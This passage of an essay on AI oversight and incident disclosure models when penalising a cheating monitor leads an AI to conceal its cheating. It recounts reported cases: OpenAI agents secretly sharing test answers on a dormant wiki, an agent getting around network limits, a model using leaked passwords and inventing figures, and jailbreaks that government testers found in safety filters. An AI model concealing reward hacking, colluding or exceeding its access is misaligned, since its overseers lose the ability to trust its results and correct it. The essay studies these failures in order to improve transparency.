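- concealed cheating: 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*

Training makes the option with the highest reward more common. Concealed cheating gets more reward than open cheating if the loss of reward that concealment prevents, *d*ₒ − *d*ₖ, is greater than the loss it causes, *c*.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. Honest work costs 0.2, and cheating and concealment cost 0.05 each. The monitor detects 90 per cent of open cheating and 20 per cent of concealed cheating.

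| Option | Before any penalty | Detected cheating earns nothing | No cheating earns anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

Before the penalty, open cheating is the best option on every task. The penalty makes honest work best on tasks the AI knows it can solve, but it makes concealed cheating best on unsolvable ones. That would change only if the monitor detected more than 85 per cent of concealed cheating, and even then open cheating would earn slightly more reward than giving up. When the AI is unsure whether it can solve a task, concealed cheating is best if it thinks there is more than a 12.5 per cent chance that the task has no solution.

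If 30 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable and the AI knows which ones, the monitor would flag 90 per cent of all attempts before the penalty and 6 per cent after it. The developer could truthfully announce that detected cheating had fallen by more than nine-tenths. But the AI would still be cheating on 30 per cent of its tasks, and the developer might not know.

Hochberg has shown what follows from these payoffs, but not that language models behave this way. He acknowledges that nobody has tested how well the conditions apply to training them. The Hugging Face attack doesn't prove that models behave this way either. Agents disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that investigators examined, but it isn't known whether training against a monitor taught them to do so.

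He also reanalysed 266 published training runs from a research dataset, in which models were penalised when a deception detector flagged them. An initial screen for low detector scores passed 119 runs. In 75 of these, the model's success rate on the coding test it could see was more than 10 percentage points higher than its rate on the full set of tests, which included hidden ones. A second check reduced the 119 runs to 67, of which 33 still had such a gap. A low detector score is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour. But the largest gaps were less common in runs with heavier penalties, so the data do not show that penalties made concealment worse.

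Hochberg prefers to remove the reward for cheating, for example by making the test files impossible to edit. The developer could also reward the AI for correctly reporting that a task is unsolvable. In the example above, that reward would have to exceed 0.70, and the developer would have to check some of the reports to keep the AI from giving up on tasks it could solve.

Hochberg suggests checking whether a penalty has worked by comparing the training monitor with an independent one that isn't used in training or in choosing which version to release. If the independent monitor detected 80 per cent of concealed cheating, it would flag 24 per cent of attempts in the example, four times as many as the training monitor. The comparison fails if the AI has learned to evade both monitors, and a gap could appear without any cheating if the monitors have different false alarm rates.

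He also wants developers to report incidents and fixes to an independent body. In each report, they would state how long they took to notice the problem, whether they penalised the behaviour or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the result. They would leave out details that a model could use to evade the monitors. This is a sensible use of operations security, since outsiders can judge whether a company checked its fix without knowing exactly how the monitor works.

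### The wiki that the agents took over

In 2026, before the Hugging Face attack became public, another group of OpenAI's agents found a way to cheat on tests, and no human noticed in time. For roughly two months, they exchanged tips about the tasks OpenAI was testing them on, using DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective then found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Any scores the agents earned with shared answers would have overstated their ability.

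No monitoring system alerted the public. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers found the activity by searching the open web. The Nightingale researchers then rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They published their report on 4 September, and Reuters broke the story the same day.

The edit history could show what the agents had done, but not what OpenAI knew about it, so Reuters relied on unnamed employees for that. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, the employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared. It denied that company lawyers had pressured employees, which leaves open whether executives had.

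OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the wiki. The date matters because OpenAI had described the Hugging Face attack in its technical report as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". A reader who knew that other OpenAI agents had been coordinating on a German website would have given less weight to the word "rare". If the people who wrote the report also knew, the description was close to a half-truth, but outsiders can't tell without the date.

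Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of any similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. Refusing to answer is not lying, but it kept the legislators from learning about the wiki from the company best placed to tell them.

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when it had received it. Nolan notes that the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. However, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, found that the deadlines in the EU code that OpenAI had signed did not cover this kind of event. OpenAI may therefore have reported late, or it may not have been required to report at all.

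Once outsiders knew what to look for, they identified agent activity on 12 other websites. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the Nightingale researchers, told Fortune (2026) that some of it came before the period covered in the original report and some after. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new sites. They could do this because the agents had written on public pages, and they would have found nothing if the agents had used only a server inside OpenAI, as those in the Hugging Face attack did.

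### What OpenAI promised to report

OpenAI argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents and that it was "past time" to define one, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, OpenAI published six new incident reports and a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for cases in which a model fails to follow human intentions. In one incident, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, used one to look for company earnings, and invented the figures it still couldn't find.

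*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's process for disclosing safety incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks. If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, though the company may issue an early notice. Security, legal duties and obligations to other affected parties can delay the details. If reviewers decide against disclosing an incident, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership.

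The slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. Both the wiki and the Hugging Face attack involved third parties, so the framework sets no firm deadline for the two incidents that prompted it. Some delay is reasonable because a company whose systems have been attacked may need time to repair them, but the owner of a dormant wiki had little to repair. OpenAI also decides which track a case belongs on.

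The deadlines also can't start until someone notices the behaviour. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest of the six incidents took place the previous October, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company had observed all six in the last six months. Both statements can be true if staff discovered the October incident much later. A developer could then keep a promise to publish within six business days of finding something, yet publish most of a year after it happened.

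OpenAI did act quickly in one early case. On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside service. The company published a report on the incident five business days later and paused the training of its most capable models.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it wrote that decisions about AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Not solved*). OpenAI's own incident reports are much better than publishing nothing, but they do not quite meet that standard, because the company chooses the incidents, holds the records and writes the accounts.

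### Reporting on models that stay inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions that every developer would answer about the models it uses internally. The questions cover any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use it.

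The questions fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities.** How do the internal models score on a few public tests, and how far ahead of the public models are they in areas such as hacking?
- **Usage.** What tasks do they perform, how long do they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safety mitigations.** What monitoring is in place, and has the company tested whether a model can fool it?
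- **Governance.** Who has access, what uses does the company prohibit, and what happens when a model behaves worryingly?

A developer would answer a fixed list of questions every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to system cards, which appear only when a company releases something. A fixed list also makes it harder to omit an awkward result without anyone noticing. The developer of the server-hacking model would have to answer the question about hacking. It could say that its internal model was much better at finding software flaws than its public ones, which would warn hospitals without revealing the method.

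The public would receive a summary, redacted if necessary. More sensitive details would go to regulators or to outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements. For now, Charnock and colleagues leave the companies to decide exactly which details go to whom. This gives the companies a great deal of discretion, even though they have the most to hide.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reporting has drawbacks. Rivals might learn about new projects or copy ways of using the models. If a company revealed that it was moving much more computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own research. Descriptions of monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it. Evidence of weak safeguards could damage a company's reputation, and some companies might avoid examining themselves too closely so that they had nothing unfavourable to disclose. Charnock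 and colleagues did not estimate how much staff time and money reporting would take, but they expect most of it to be spent when a company first sets up its reporting.

They also admit that outsiders could not easily verify the answers, though they think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since a record exposes a false answer only if someone obtains contrary evidence, and the company holds nearly all the evidence about its internal models. California's maximum fine is also small compared with what a delayed launch could cost a large developer. The questions would be most useful if someone outside the company could check at least a sample of the answers.

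### Reviewers who see the unredacted report

One way to check a developer's claims is to let a trusted outsider read what the public can't. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which assessed the danger that the company's own models might secretly work against it. In a review published in 2025, METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument.

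Such a review can establish, at least in a competent reviewer's opinion, that the redacted passages do not contradict the published conclusion. This helps because the main weakness of a marked redaction is that readers normally have to trust its label. But the reviewer sees only the report and whatever else the company provides. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic gave METR "pre-existing internal materials" and answered its questions. If Anthropic had never run an important test, or had left a bad result out of both versions, reading the redacted passages would not have revealed it. The public has to trust METR's judgement and independence, while METR depends on Anthropic for a fair picture.

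Reviewers learn more when they can test systems themselves. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A weakness he could demonstrate was real, whatever Anthropic had told him. Finding none would have proved much less, because he had limited time and access to only part of the system.

After an incident, reviewers can also compare a company's account with its records. OpenAI cooperated with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The public got a far more detailed account than it otherwise would have, but the investigators still depended on records from OpenAI.

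The most serious criticism of these reviews is that the developer controls their scope. It decides whether to invite reviewers, which models they may use, how long they have and which documents they see. It may also influence what they publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams required the right to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this condition, but readers could not know whether an unfavourable version would have appeared.

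A developer has a legitimate reason to read a reviewer's draft, since the reviewer might accidentally reveal a trade secret or a security weakness. To prevent this, the developer would need only the right to ask for specific secrets to be removed. The reviewer could mark each removal and keep control over its conclusions. It could also list the materials it requested and the company refused to provide. Readers would then know whether "we found no serious problem" followed a thorough search or one limited to what the company chose to show.

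A reviewer that depends on invitations has another reason to be lenient, because a company it embarrasses may not invite it back. Reviewing several companies at once may reduce this pressure, since one company's refusal would stand out. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. But METR would find it hard to tell whether a company had withheld its most alarming model. Hochberg argues that outside auditors need deeper access than they typically get, and that a company's restraint should not depend on its goodwill.

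### Government testers

Governments have found weaknesses that developers missed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways around the filters, including disguising requests in code and using "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of forbidden request. The companies then strengthened the filters.

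These tests prove that particular attacks worked on particular versions, but not that the repaired filters are secure or that the version released later is the one the government tested. A government can give staff with security clearances classified information about real attackers, which most private reviewers lack. In principle it can also compel a company to cooperate, though these tests were voluntary.

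The public has to trust the agency as well as the developer. An agency may keep an alarming result secret for good security reasons, or because officials want the launch to go ahead. This is harder to judge in the United States, where the framework is unpublished and outsiders cannot tell what the testers were supposed to look for. An agency could disclose which model and version it tested, the broad subjects of the tests, and whether it was able to complete them. That would give attackers little help, and it would stop a developer from presenting a brief look at one problem as general government approval.

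### Employees who speak up

Outside testers usually have to work from what a company shows them, but employees may already know what it has left out. The wiki incident shows how evidence from the two groups can be combined. The researchers had a public record that anyone could inspect, and the employees could explain that the company had known about it.

A whistleblower's account is less conclusive without such a record. An employee may have seen one frightening test result without knowing that a later test contradicted it, or may hold a grudge. Internal documents are stronger evidence than memories, but someone still has to verify that they are genuine and complete. If the source remains anonymous, the public must rely on a journalist or official to verify them.

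The absence of whistleblowers is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because people who speak up can lose a great deal. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that could put their vested shares in the company at risk if they criticised it. After reporters exposed these terms, OpenAI released former employees from them. The unnamed employees in the wiki case described less formal pressure.

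California's SB 53 protects some of these people. A frontier developer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a concealed test would need protection from other laws, and SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It also offers little help to an employee whose concern falls short of a catastrophic risk, and most people would probably have put 17,000 strange posts on an abandoned wiki in that category.

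### A sealed report with a public fingerprint

A developer could publish a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of any sealed test report, so that others could check whether the report had been changed without having to read it. Anthropic and OpenAI could have done this with their withheld timeline. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any document into a string of 64 letters and digits, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string.

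The developer would add a long random string to the report, so that nobody could test guesses about its contents against the fingerprint, then publish the fingerprint somewhere it could not later edit, such as a newspaper or a regulator's register. Once the developer released the report and the string, anyone could recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

A dishonest company might prepare two versions beforehand, one alarming and one reassuring, and try to make both produce the same fingerprint. With SHA-256, this should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around ten trillion years for a computer making a billion billion attempts per second. This estimate assumes that nobody finds a weakness in the hash function, and people may be less confident of that after the events of late 2026.

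If a report matches its published fingerprint, it existed by the date the fingerprint was published and nobody has changed it since. The report could still be wrong. If the testers used weak elicitation, for example, their score would be misleading and the fingerprint would still match. People therefore have to trust the developer about the report's contents until someone can check them.

A match also doesn't prove that the report was the only one. The developer could publish fingerprints of five reports and later reveal only the most flattering one. It could avoid that suspicion by numbering every test and publishing a fingerprint of each plan before the test began, then another of each result. Anyone could then ask about a missing number or a plan without a result. Medical researchers register trials in advance for much the same reason, to stop people from quietly dropping disappointing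 ones.

The method can also make redactions easier to check. The developer would calculate a separate fingerprint for each passage, using a different random string each time, and then a single fingerprint for the entire list. It could publish most passages immediately and leave the rest sealed. If it released a sealed passage about an old software flaw years later, readers could confirm that those exact words had been in the original report and judge whether the reason given for the redaction had been honest.

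A company might still refuse to open the report, or claim to have lost it. To guard against this, the company could give a sealed copy to a regulator or court, with instructions to open it on a fixed date, or earlier if a serious incident occurred. The company would have to trust the regulator or court to keep the contents secret until then, and the extra copy could be stolen.

Publishing a fingerprint tells everyone that a sealed document exists. If a developer published one only after an alarming test, rivals and spies would soon learn that a new fingerprint meant a worrying result. To avoid this, the developer would have to publish one for every model on a regular schedule, including models with unremarkable results.
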